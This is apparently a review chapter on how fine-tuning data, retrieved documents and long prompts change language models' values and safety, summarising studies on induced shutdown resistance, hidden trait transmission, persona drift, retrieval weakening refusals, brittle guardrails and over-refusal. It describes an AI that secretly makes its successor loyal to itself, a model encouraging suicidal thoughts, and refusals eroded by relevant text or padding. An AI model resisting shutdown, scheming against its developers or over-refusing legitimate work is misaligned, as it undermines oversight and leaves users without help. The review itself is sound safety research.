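Some training data changes a model's character without containing anything harmful. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it were in the 19th century. This matters for updates because new collections of web text contain many old pages.

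Ye and colleagues used automated searches to find more such datasets. The searches tested each dataset, which had about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on it. They found 6,575 datasets that each encouraged one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets correctly picked a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86% of trials.

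The large total does not mean that such data is common. The methods selected or optimised text for these effects, and a dataset could qualify with a fairly small increase in the behaviour. But at least one case arose by accident, when a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

The model that writes the training text can also affect the values of the model trained on it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Training on these numbers could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Teams that update models often have another model reword the source text, so they have reason to check that model as well as the text.

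### Documents that change beliefs

The experiments so far used prompts with answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used plain documents, which are closer to the text in continued pretraining. They chose 24 false claims and had a model write articles, textbook passages and other documents in which each claim was true. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they put the claim in the original model's prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions.

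Models not only stated the implanted claims but usually applied them in tasks, whether the claims came from training or from the prompt. For example, one claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and one of the tests was to write code for a smart oven.

The researchers challenged the claim by telling the model that its training had included something false, or by having Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had the claim only in the prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The trained models' internal representations of plausible claims were also much like those of facts learned in pretraining.

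If the hospital's assistant were trained on the 20 mg limit, it might keep to it when a nurse insists on 40 mg, while an assistant that has the limit only in its prompt might give in. But if the training documents gave a wrong dose, a nurse would find it just as hard to talk the assistant out of it.

The evidence is weaker for events after the cutoff, which are the closest match to a real update. The original model already found many of these claims plausible. In one test it also declined to answer half of the questions because the event was too recent, and the scores exclude these refusals. When trained without the ordinary web pages and a special marker at the start of each document, the model also tended to mention the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions.

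### Documents about how AI behaves

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, amounting to about 1% of the training data. One model's documents showed an AI behaving badly in a high-stakes situation, and the other's showed an AI behaving well.

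Each question in the test described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. For instance, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers had written synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

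| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on questions without matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may be partly because the small model struggled to tell the options apart. After post-training, the model that had read the bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did.

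The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. Adding a much smaller amount of these documents, 500 million tokens, in a final round of continued pretraining worked almost as well. It gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. Continued pretraining to add new knowledge could therefore also change a model's conduct if the new text says much about AI, though text such as dosing guidelines rarely does.

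### Why the effect survived further training

Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same, but the researchers did not test why.

One possible explanation is elasticity, a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour, which may also help explain the loss of refusal. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this tendency is stronger in larger models. Elasticity would protect good behaviour learned in pretraining, but it should also have moved the ordinary model back towards its higher pretrained rate of misaligned choices, and it did not.

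A simpler explanation is that the further training was unlikely to change the models much. They had already been trained on the multiple-choice questions in earlier stages, and Python exercises have little to do with how an AI should behave. Since the models without the good examples were stable too, the experiment does not show that values learned in pretraining are unusually durable.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) got a less durable result in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other scored 40.4%. The table shows how the scores changed as they added ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals.

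| Ordinary examples added | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The last difference is not statistically significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results conflict with *Alignment Pretraining* because of the order of training. They added their documents to a finished assistant, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used far less text, about 5 million tokens of documents compared with at least 500 million.

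The initial gap between documents and questions is also hard to interpret. The model trained on documents was trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the one trained on questions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had also written the documents, and documents by two other models produced lower scores. Still, the experiment gives a harmless example of values changing separately from refusal behaviour. Training on the documents made the model more compassionate towards animals and people but did not significantly change its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

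### Drift during a conversation

A model's character can also shift while its weights stay the same. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and recorded its average hidden state in each role. The assistant axis is the direction

v = (average state as the assistant) − (average state across the roles)

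The position of a hidden state h on this axis is the dot product ⟨h, v⟩. A low dot product means the model has moved away from its usual character.

Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

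To test whether models became more harmful as they moved away from the assistant end, the researchers gave them a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. Distance had a moderate correlation with harmful answers, at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, since models playing a demon complied more often than models playing an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

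Lu and colleagues also devised a repair called activation capping, which keeps the position from falling below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, the position is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the position up to 5. A state at position 7 does not change. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on general tests. This result comes from prompts that deliberately assigned harmful roles, and the evidence for natural conversations is limited to individual cases.

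None of these conversations included retrieved documents. A nurse's short question about a dose resembles the practical requests that kept the models in character. Conversations in which a patient confides in the hospital's assistant are a greater concern, however the hospital keeps the assistant's information current.

### Retrieval and fairness

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) found that retrieval can make answers less fair even when the collection contains no biased passages. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models with and without retrieval. One test, BBQ, consists of questions that invite stereotypes. Some of the questions don't include enough information to answer them, so the correct response is that the answer is unknown.

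When the models retrieved text from a fully curated collection, fairness fell in most of BBQ's categories, and it fell consistently for age, gender and social class in the GPT models. All four models also became less fair at predicting students' reading scores. Hu and colleagues attribute this to greater confidence, because models with retrieved text less often answered that they did not know.

The scoring formula shows how confidence alone can have this effect. For questions without enough information, the bias score is

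bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1)

where b is the share of stereotyped answers among those other than "unknown". Suppose b is 0.6 with and without retrieval, but accuracy falls from 95% to 80% because the model guesses more. The bias score then rises from 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04. The model's prejudice is the same as before, but it acts on it four times as often.

The design may exaggerate the problem for ordinary collections. Hu and colleagues built the curated passages from BBQ questions that contained enough information to answer them, along with the correct answers. A passage that correctly identifies the culprit in one story could lead a model to name someone in a similar story where the culprit is unknown. The hospital faces a similar risk if a retrieved case report about one patient leads the assistant to answer too confidently about another.

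Summarising the retrieved text before passing it to the model reduced bias more than any other technique tested. The tests used biased passages and a measure of toxic language, so summarising may not restore the lost "unknown" answers.

### How long the changes last and how to undo them

| Change | Nature of the added text | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful answers | In every conversation, until the weights change | Return to earlier weights; harmless retraining helps partly |
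| Beliefs from documents | False claims, mostly about harmless subjects | Through four turns of debate; nobody tested it against later training | Return to earlier weights |
| Conduct learned from text about AI | Good or bad examples of AI behaviour | Good effects survived post-training and 728 million harmless tokens | Not tested |
| Compassion for animals | Harmless documents | Much weaker after 2,500 ordinary examples | Further ordinary training weakens it |
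| Drift in conversation | Mostly harmless conversation | Depends mainly on the latest message | Start a new conversation or cap the hidden states |
| Loss of fairness with retrieval | Curated passages | As long as the passages are in the context | Remove the passages |

The entry for conversation is based on a further finding by Lu and colleagues that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. Returning to practical questions would therefore probably bring the model most of the way back, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

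The most reliable fixes also remove the new knowledge. If the hospital restores the earlier weights or deletes the retrieved passages, the assistant no longer has the 20 mg limit. Fixes that keep the knowledge are less complete. Gulati and Raval retrained their misaligned model on harmless examples and, separately, adjusted its hidden states while it answered. Retraining worked better, but neither method removed all of the harmful behaviour.

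Before an update, developers may be able to make a model's values harder to change. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for beneficial traits. After this training, harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour less than they changed a comparison model's. The hospital could not do this training itself on a closed commercial model.

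## Experiments with harmless retrieved documents

Retrieval leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can't erase safety training as fine-tuning can. But several teams have found that models comply with harmful requests more often when given retrieved text, even when that text is harmless. Some of the teams attribute this to the content of the documents, and others to retrieval itself. If the content is the cause, a hospital might be able to protect its assistant by removing problematic documents from its collection.

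### Unsafe answers from safe passages

An and colleagues put their 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 answers to about 514. Wikipedia has articles on explosives and poisons, which might seem to explain the increase, but the retrieved passages were safe in 94.7% of cases. With safe passages, 7.9% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 31.5% with unsafe passages. The overall rate is the weighted average:

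0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.48% + 1.67% ≈ 9.2%

About 82% of the unsafe answers (7.48 out of 9.15) therefore occurred when the retrieved passages were safe. If a perfect filter replaced every unsafe passage with a safe one and nothing else changed, the rate of unsafe answers would fall only to about 7.9%, roughly 26 times the rate without retrieval.

An and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is that a model may repurpose a harmless passage, which requires the passage to contain usable information. In an invented example, an article on how police trace stolen cars also contains what a thief needs to know to avoid being traced. The second is that the passages may prompt the model to add harmful details from its weights, despite the instruction to use only the supplied text. This may require only a passage on the right subject.

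### Separating the answer from the topic

In September 2026, Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested these possibilities separately with RAG-Safety-Bench. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions, each with an answer in a known Wikipedia article, under four conditions: no documents, the article with the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless articles. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check that the same-topic articles did not contain the answer. The table shows how often each model gave the specific information requested.

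| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The article with the answer roughly tripled this share for Gemma and raised it more than sixfold for Llama. Since these are ordinary encyclopedia articles, a collection can cause this even if nobody planted anything in it. Harmful answers tended to increase most for weapons, drugs, assault, terrorism and cyberattacks. Ministral and Qwen also gave many more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm, which would matter for a hospital.

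Models that answered harmless questions more accurately when given the right document tended to answer harmful ones less accurately (correlation −0.70). With only five models, this could easily be chance, but it suggests that a model can be good at using documents and still refuse to use them for harm.

These figures measure accuracy, and an accurate answer may not be labelled harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore also counted the answers that at least two of their three judge models labelled unsafe. By this measure too, every model did worst with the article that contained the answer. With on-topic articles, the rate of unsafe answers for Gemma, Llama and Ministral was about the same as without documents or lower, while Phi's was slightly higher and Qwen's was clearly higher.

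For example, Qwen refused to answer a question about spreading a chemical agent when it had no documents, but answered when given the article containing the answer. When given on-topic articles, it said that they lacked the information, then listed steps of its own. When given random articles, it said only that they lacked the information. This fits the idea that on-topic articles release knowledge the model already has. In the table, on-topic articles hardly changed how often Qwen supplied the requested information, so most of its additional harmful answers probably contained other dangerous details.

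The results for Llama seem to conflict with those of An and colleagues, who saw a large rise in a slightly older Llama model with mostly safe passages. But a passage can be safe and still contain the answer to a harmful question. An and colleagues did not check their safe passages for such answers, so some of the 82% may reflect the model repurposing the kind of information that RAG-Safety-Bench kept out of its on-topic articles.

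### Unwilling and uninformed refusals

A judge model sorted the refusals in RAG-Safety-Bench into those based on safety and those based on missing information ("uninformed" refusals). Uninformed refusals generally became more common with on-topic articles and more common still with random ones. The sorting has errors, and in nearly all the cases where human annotators disagreed with the judge, they thought the tested model had not refused. Typically it had apologised for lacking the right documents and then helped anyway.

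All five models gave the fewest harmful answers when the retrieved documents were random articles. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that a long context alone does not make models unsafe. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt told the models to answer only from the documents. Models could have refused because the articles lacked the requested information, which could hide a loss of safety.

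### Agents that search for themselves

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied agents, in which the model decides whether to search and writes its own queries. They connected five models to Wikipedia or the open web. They also tested copies of the four open models that had no retrieval and whose internal refusal direction had been removed. The table gives refusal rates on the harder of their two sets of harmful requests, with margins of error of 4 to 12 points.

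| Model | Original, no retrieval | Refusal removed, no retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 10% | 62% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 58% | 65% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 24% | 63% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 46% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | not tested | 68% | 57% |

Yu and colleagues say that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than models that have no retrieval and have had their refusals removed. The refusal rates in the table don't fit this claim, because every agent refused more often than the altered copy of the same model. Their stereotyping tests fit it better. On one test, scored from 1 to 5 with higher scores for less stereotyped answers, the altered Gemma scored 4.39 and the original Gemma with retrieval from Wikipedia scored 2.22.

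Some prompts included a reminder to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards. This reminder raised the web agent's refusal rate from 62% to 79% for Llama and from 57% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini, but did not improve Mistral's.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues varied the amount and accuracy of retrieval for Llama 3.2 3B. One agent retrieved a single document, another searched four times and took ten documents each time, and a third did the same with better search terms. Most of the drop in refusals appeared with the single document. Extra documents made little further difference, and better searches did not make the agent less safe. The researchers concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text causes the drop.

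The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion, because it had no condition with irrelevant documents. An agent that receives a harmful request will usually search for something related to it, so even the single document was probably on topic. Yu and colleagues measured search accuracy on ordinary factual claims, not on the harmful requests. They also mention the agents' new instructions to search and answer as a possible cause.

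*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares setups to separate the effect of agents from the effect of retrieval. In one, the software always searched Wikipedia for the user's request and added the results. In another, an agent could choose whether to search. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests.

| Model | No retrieval | Automatic retrieval | Agent |
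|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

All three Qwen models were less safe with automatic retrieval than as agents, and the Mistral-based model was about equally safe in both setups. This suggests that giving a model the role of an agent is not the main problem. An agent can refuse before it retrieves any documents, which may explain why the largest Qwen agent was about as safe as the model on its own.

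Zhan and colleagues also found that harmful answers were rarest when the agent had not searched and most common when it had written an unsafe query. This doesn't prove that searching causes harmful answers, since an agent already inclined to help with a crime is more likely to search for how to commit it.

### Content or the act of retrieving

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran the most direct test in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They collected 1,405 real web pages relevant to 320 harmful requests and saved copies so every model read the same text. They gave the pages to eight open models of 3 to 32 billion weights, varying how the pages were delivered. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

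| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Harmful request only | 1.80 |
| Relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Relevant page fetched before the harmful request | 2.44 |
| Relevant page fetched in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Irrelevant page fetched in response to the harmful request | 1.72 |

Pasting the page into the prompt without using a tool produced 0.67 of the 0.86-point rise in harm (78%). Fetching an irrelevant page produced no rise. The main cause is therefore relevant content. The act of retrieval plays a smaller part. Harm was 0.22 points higher when the model fetched the page after seeing the harmful request than when it had fetched the page beforehand. Nawal and colleagues call this a commitment bias, meaning that a model that has started to act on a request is less likely to refuse it. In a separate check, adding a harmless exchange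 before the request lowered harm by only 0.10 points, so the extra turn does not explain the whole difference.

The score for irrelevant pages has the same weakness as the random-article results in RAG-Safety-Bench. Because the request was for an answer "based on the content", a model given irrelevant pages may refuse because it lacks information. Such refusals could hide a small harmful effect of fetching. The gap between the two timings fell from 0.22 to 0.12 with irrelevant pages.

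The pages also differed in their attitude to the harmful behaviour, from warnings against it to instructions for it. Nawal and colleagues summarise the rise in harm as

ΔH = α + βB + γs

where B is 1 if the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request and 0 if it has fetched it earlier, and s runs from 0 for a page that opposes the behaviour to 1 for one that enables it. The term α is the effect of relevance alone. From their averages, β is 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22, and γ is 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66, the difference between enabling and opposing pages. Opposing pages fetched in response to the request raised harm by 2.25 − 1.80 = 0.45. If β is the same for every type of page, α is about 0.23.

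Even pages that warned against the behaviour made models more harmful on average. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat until it had read a page for fire wardens about evacuating a building. The page had nothing about writing threats, so the model must have supplied that part itself. The harmful details in such answers were often absent from the page, and hiding the subject's key terms made models refuse again. Both findings support the idea that the pages release knowledge the model already has.

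The average effect differed greatly between model families. Warning pages raised harm by an average of 0.70 for the four Qwen models and 0.20 for the other four. Harm rose by 0.93 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 0.05 for Gemma-3-12B. RAG-Safety-Bench tested the same three models and found that on-topic text without the answer made only Qwen clearly worse. The two studies' results agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Relevant text can lead a model to reveal harmful knowledge, but how readily this happens depends on the model. Because many of the experiments used Qwen models, the effect may look more general than it is.

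### Cleaning the collection

A hospital can't solve this problem by removing irrelevant documents, because it uses retrieval to find relevant ones, such as dosing guidelines. Those guidelines are also relevant when someone asks how to poison a patient, and a poisoner could misuse the maximum dose they list.

Filters also missed most dangerous pages. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled the harmful behaviour and 18.8% of those that opposed it. When Zhan and colleagues removed unsafe documents from the results of a search-trained Qwen2.5-7B agent, its rate of unsafe answers fell only from 36.3% to 35.2%. Blocking unsafe queries lowered the rate to 31.1%.

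Much of the effect remained when the text was shortened. Average harm was still 0.58 points above the level without retrieval with summaries instead of full pages, and 0.88 points above it with only the best-matching extracts. Using extracts may even concentrate the problem, because the search selects the parts closest to the harmful request.

Checking the request and the page together worked better. Llama Guard 3 blocked 86.1% of the harmful request-page pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. But when Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, it blocked only 35.0%. Its decisions depended mostly on the request, so a user who hides the purpose of a question would often get past it.

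### Closed commercial models

Commercial models showed the same tendency, in some cases very weakly. In tests that excluded copyright requests, warning pages raised the average harm score by 0.09 for GPT-4 and by 0.07 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rise of 0.07 is equivalent to about two requests in 100 changing from refusal to full compliance. The score rose much more for Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.39) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.61).

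GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 75% to 57% with web access, another sign that commercial safety training doesn't always carry over to retrieval. However, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, o4-mini and both Gemini models came out before 2026, and their results may not apply to current models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service and could have led to a ban. They have invited researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results.

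### Training a search agent to stay safe

If filtering documents achieves little, the alternative is to change how the model behaves when it has them. Zhan and colleagues first trained agents on trivia questions, rewarding correct answers and using no safety data. This made the agents search more. The 7-billion-weight Qwen agent's unsafe answers on the 313 requests rose from 27.3% to 36.3% after training with PPO, a common algorithm, but fell to 20.0% with GRPO, another common one. So training for usefulness alone does not always reduce safety, although the paper presents the rise as the general result.

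The SafeSearch method mixes about 79,000 ordinary questions with 12,204 harmful requests. On a harmful request, an unsafe answer earns F = −1.5, and a well-formatted safe one earns between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it is. A safe answer can explain the law or point to professional help, so a bare refusal earns less. The agent also receives a small reward or penalty for each of up to three searches:

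reward = F + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)

where v is 1 for a safe query, −3.5 for an unsafe one and 0 if there was no search. An agent that makes one unsafe search and then gives a safe answer with a helpfulness of 2 earns 2 − 0.035 = 1.965. (During training, this reward is then halved to balance it against the reward for trivia.)

With PPO, SafeSearch reduced the 7-billion-weight agent's unsafe answers on the 313 requests from 36.3% to 0.2%, and on a broader set of 919 from 32.4% to 2.2%. Trivia accuracy did not fall. Without the reward for safe searches, the rates were 5.8% and 8.9%, a surprisingly large difference for such a small term. The 3-billion-weight agent improved less, and nearly half of its answers to requests disguised with jailbreaking techniques were still unsafe.

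Some of the improvement came from searching less. On the 313 harmful requests, the trained agent searched 4.9% of the time, compared with 68.6% after training on trivia alone. Not searching is sensible when a user asks for help with a crime, but a nurse's question about a lethal dose can look similar. The trivia tests don't measure whether the agent would still look up the answer for the nurse.

### Safety filters that read retrieved text

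Many systems use a separate model, called a guardrail, to block unsafe questions or answers. Retrieved text can disturb this model too. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five guardrails 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia passages. They measured how often the label changed:

flip rate = number of changed labels / number of cases

When the guardrails judged questions, 10.9% of labels changed on average, and 72% of these changes turned a correct label into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. 24% of its labels changed, about 90% of them from correct to wrong. Out of 100 harmful questions, it would miss about 22 that it had caught before and catch about 2 that it had missed. When the guardrails judged answers instead, 8.4% of labels changed on average. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that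 64% were for the worse.

A single passage caused most of the instability. When the guardrails judged questions, random passages disturbed three of them less than relevant passages did, but disturbed the other two more. The answering models that Nawal and colleagues tested, by contrast, became more harmful only with relevant pages. Asking the guardrails to reason more carefully, or telling them about the retrieved text, helped only slightly.

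A simple precaution is to show the guardrail only the user's question and the final answer. Nawal and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard 3. Attack success after filtering was 5.1% with retrieval and 3.6% without it, but the guardrail wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of acceptable answers. Hospital staff would probably stop using an assistant that blocked so many acceptable answers.

### Refusing harmless questions

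Retrieved text can also make the answering model too cautious. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions with sets of three, five or seven passages. Most of the sets contained some harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, and refused more often as the number of harmful ones grew. Its refusals were most common for chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

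The models may have refused some of these questions because they lacked the information to answer them. The prompt told them to use only the passages, and a set of only harmful passages may not contain the answer to a harmless question. The 53.4% figure also comes from a collection with an unusually high share of harmful passages. A hospital index would rarely return several harmful passages at once, although a search of the open web might.

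Maskey and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting the model's hidden states. They averaged the states for harmless questions that the model answered, subtracted the average for those it wrongly refused, and called the difference v. While the model writes, each state h becomes

h + αv

with α setting the strength. Over-refusal fell to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen. However, they chose the settings using part of the test set, and the published results do not show how often the adjusted models still refused harmful questions.

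Irrelevant text causes a milder form of the problem. Zhou, Huang and colleagues found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?* that models given only irrelevant documents tended to decline questions they could otherwise have answered correctly. If the hospital's search returns the wrong guidelines, the assistant may tell the nurse it has no answer, which is inconvenient but safer than repeating the outdated 40 mg limit from its weights.

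### Retrieving examples of refusal

Retrieved text can also improve safety. In *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Halloran (2026) studied models that can read and change files through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. The harmful requests were polite and contained no alarming words. For example, a user might ask for a quick look at log files that could contain passwords.

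Halloran's method, RAG-Pref, searches a store of example responses and adds both good and bad ones to the model's context. Good examples include refusals of attacks and correct uses of the tools, while bad examples include tool calls that carry out an attack. An instruction tells the model to follow the good examples and avoid the bad. For comparison, Halloran also used the same examples to train models with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a safety-focused variant, SafeDPO. The table gives refusal rates on 115 test attacks.

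| Model | Original | DPO | SafeDPO | RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32% | 45% | 47% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 43% | 45% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 14% | 15% | 13% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 16% | 18% | 19% | 64% |

RAG-Pref beat both kinds of fine-tuning in four of the five models. The exception was the smallest Llama, perhaps because it is less able to learn from examples in its prompt. Combining RAG-Pref with SafeDPO raised that model's refusal rate to 88%. Ordinary retrieval, which doesn't contrast good and bad examples, lowered refusal rates in two models.

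Halloran also gives a mathematical argument for including the bad examples. If X is the request, Y the answer, G the retrieved good examples and B the bad ones, the additional information that B provides about Y is

I(Y; B | X, G) ≥ 0

This mutual information can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the bad examples influence the answer. It measures the amount of influence, but not whether the influence is beneficial. Bad examples that taught the model how to carry out an attack would also give a positive value. The evidence of a benefit comes from the refusal rates.

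Those rates come from a favourable test, because the test attacks came from the same process as the stored ones and the search could probably find close matches. An attacker who knew the contents of the store might do better. The study also did not measure how often models with the safety examples refused harmless requests about files, so a refusal rate of 95% is hard to interpret. The good examples include ordinary uses of the tools, which may limit over-refusal.

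This approach is attractive for the hospital because it works without access to the model's weights. Staff could store examples of dangerous dose questions that the assistant should decline and legitimate ones that it should answer, and could correct these examples as easily as the guidelines. They would have to control who can edit the store, since an outsider with write access could add examples of the assistant answering dangerous questions.

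## Experiments with long documents in the prompt

An application that loads a whole manual includes pages that the question doesn't need. The nurse's question about one drug arrives with 200,000 tokens about every drug in the hospital, including their dangerous doses. If the developer's instructions come first and the question last, the entire manual separates them. Coding agents similarly load a file of the developer's policies at the start of every session, and those policies apply to every task in that session, according to *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026).

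Researchers first noticed a safety problem with long prompts in many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. More recent experiments use ordinary text. Most of the evidence on very long prompts comes from padding, or adding filler text to make a prompt longer. Tests with real documents used shorter texts or measured something other than refusal. None of these experiments measured refusal with a complete manual or a library's documentation in the prompt. They also didn't compare a model's values with and without the document, so the closest evidence is the drift seen in long conversations.

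### Agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested four models on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with simulated tools such as web search and email. Some tasks were harmful, such as fraud or disinformation, and others were harmless. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would come from the padding rather than the difficulty of the task.

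The experiments used four kinds of padding: random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the type of harm, and descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. The padding came before or after the task. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
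| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens, the longest test | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

The two figures for Grok differ because the paper contradicts itself. Its abstract gives a final refusal rate of about 10%, while its results section describes a fall to half the original 80%. Refusals clearly fell, but by an uncertain amount. Grok's score on harmful tasks also dropped severely between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so Grok refused less often with padding but did not get better at those tasks.

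GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value, and refusals explain only part of that. The share of tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. If refused tasks earn nothing, its average score on the remaining tasks must have changed by a factor c, where

(0.60 / 0.95) × c = 1/3

so c is about 0.53. The model was therefore roughly half as good at the harmful tasks it attempted, which matches the halving of its score on harmless ones. This is only approximate, since an agent that refuses partway through can earn some credit.

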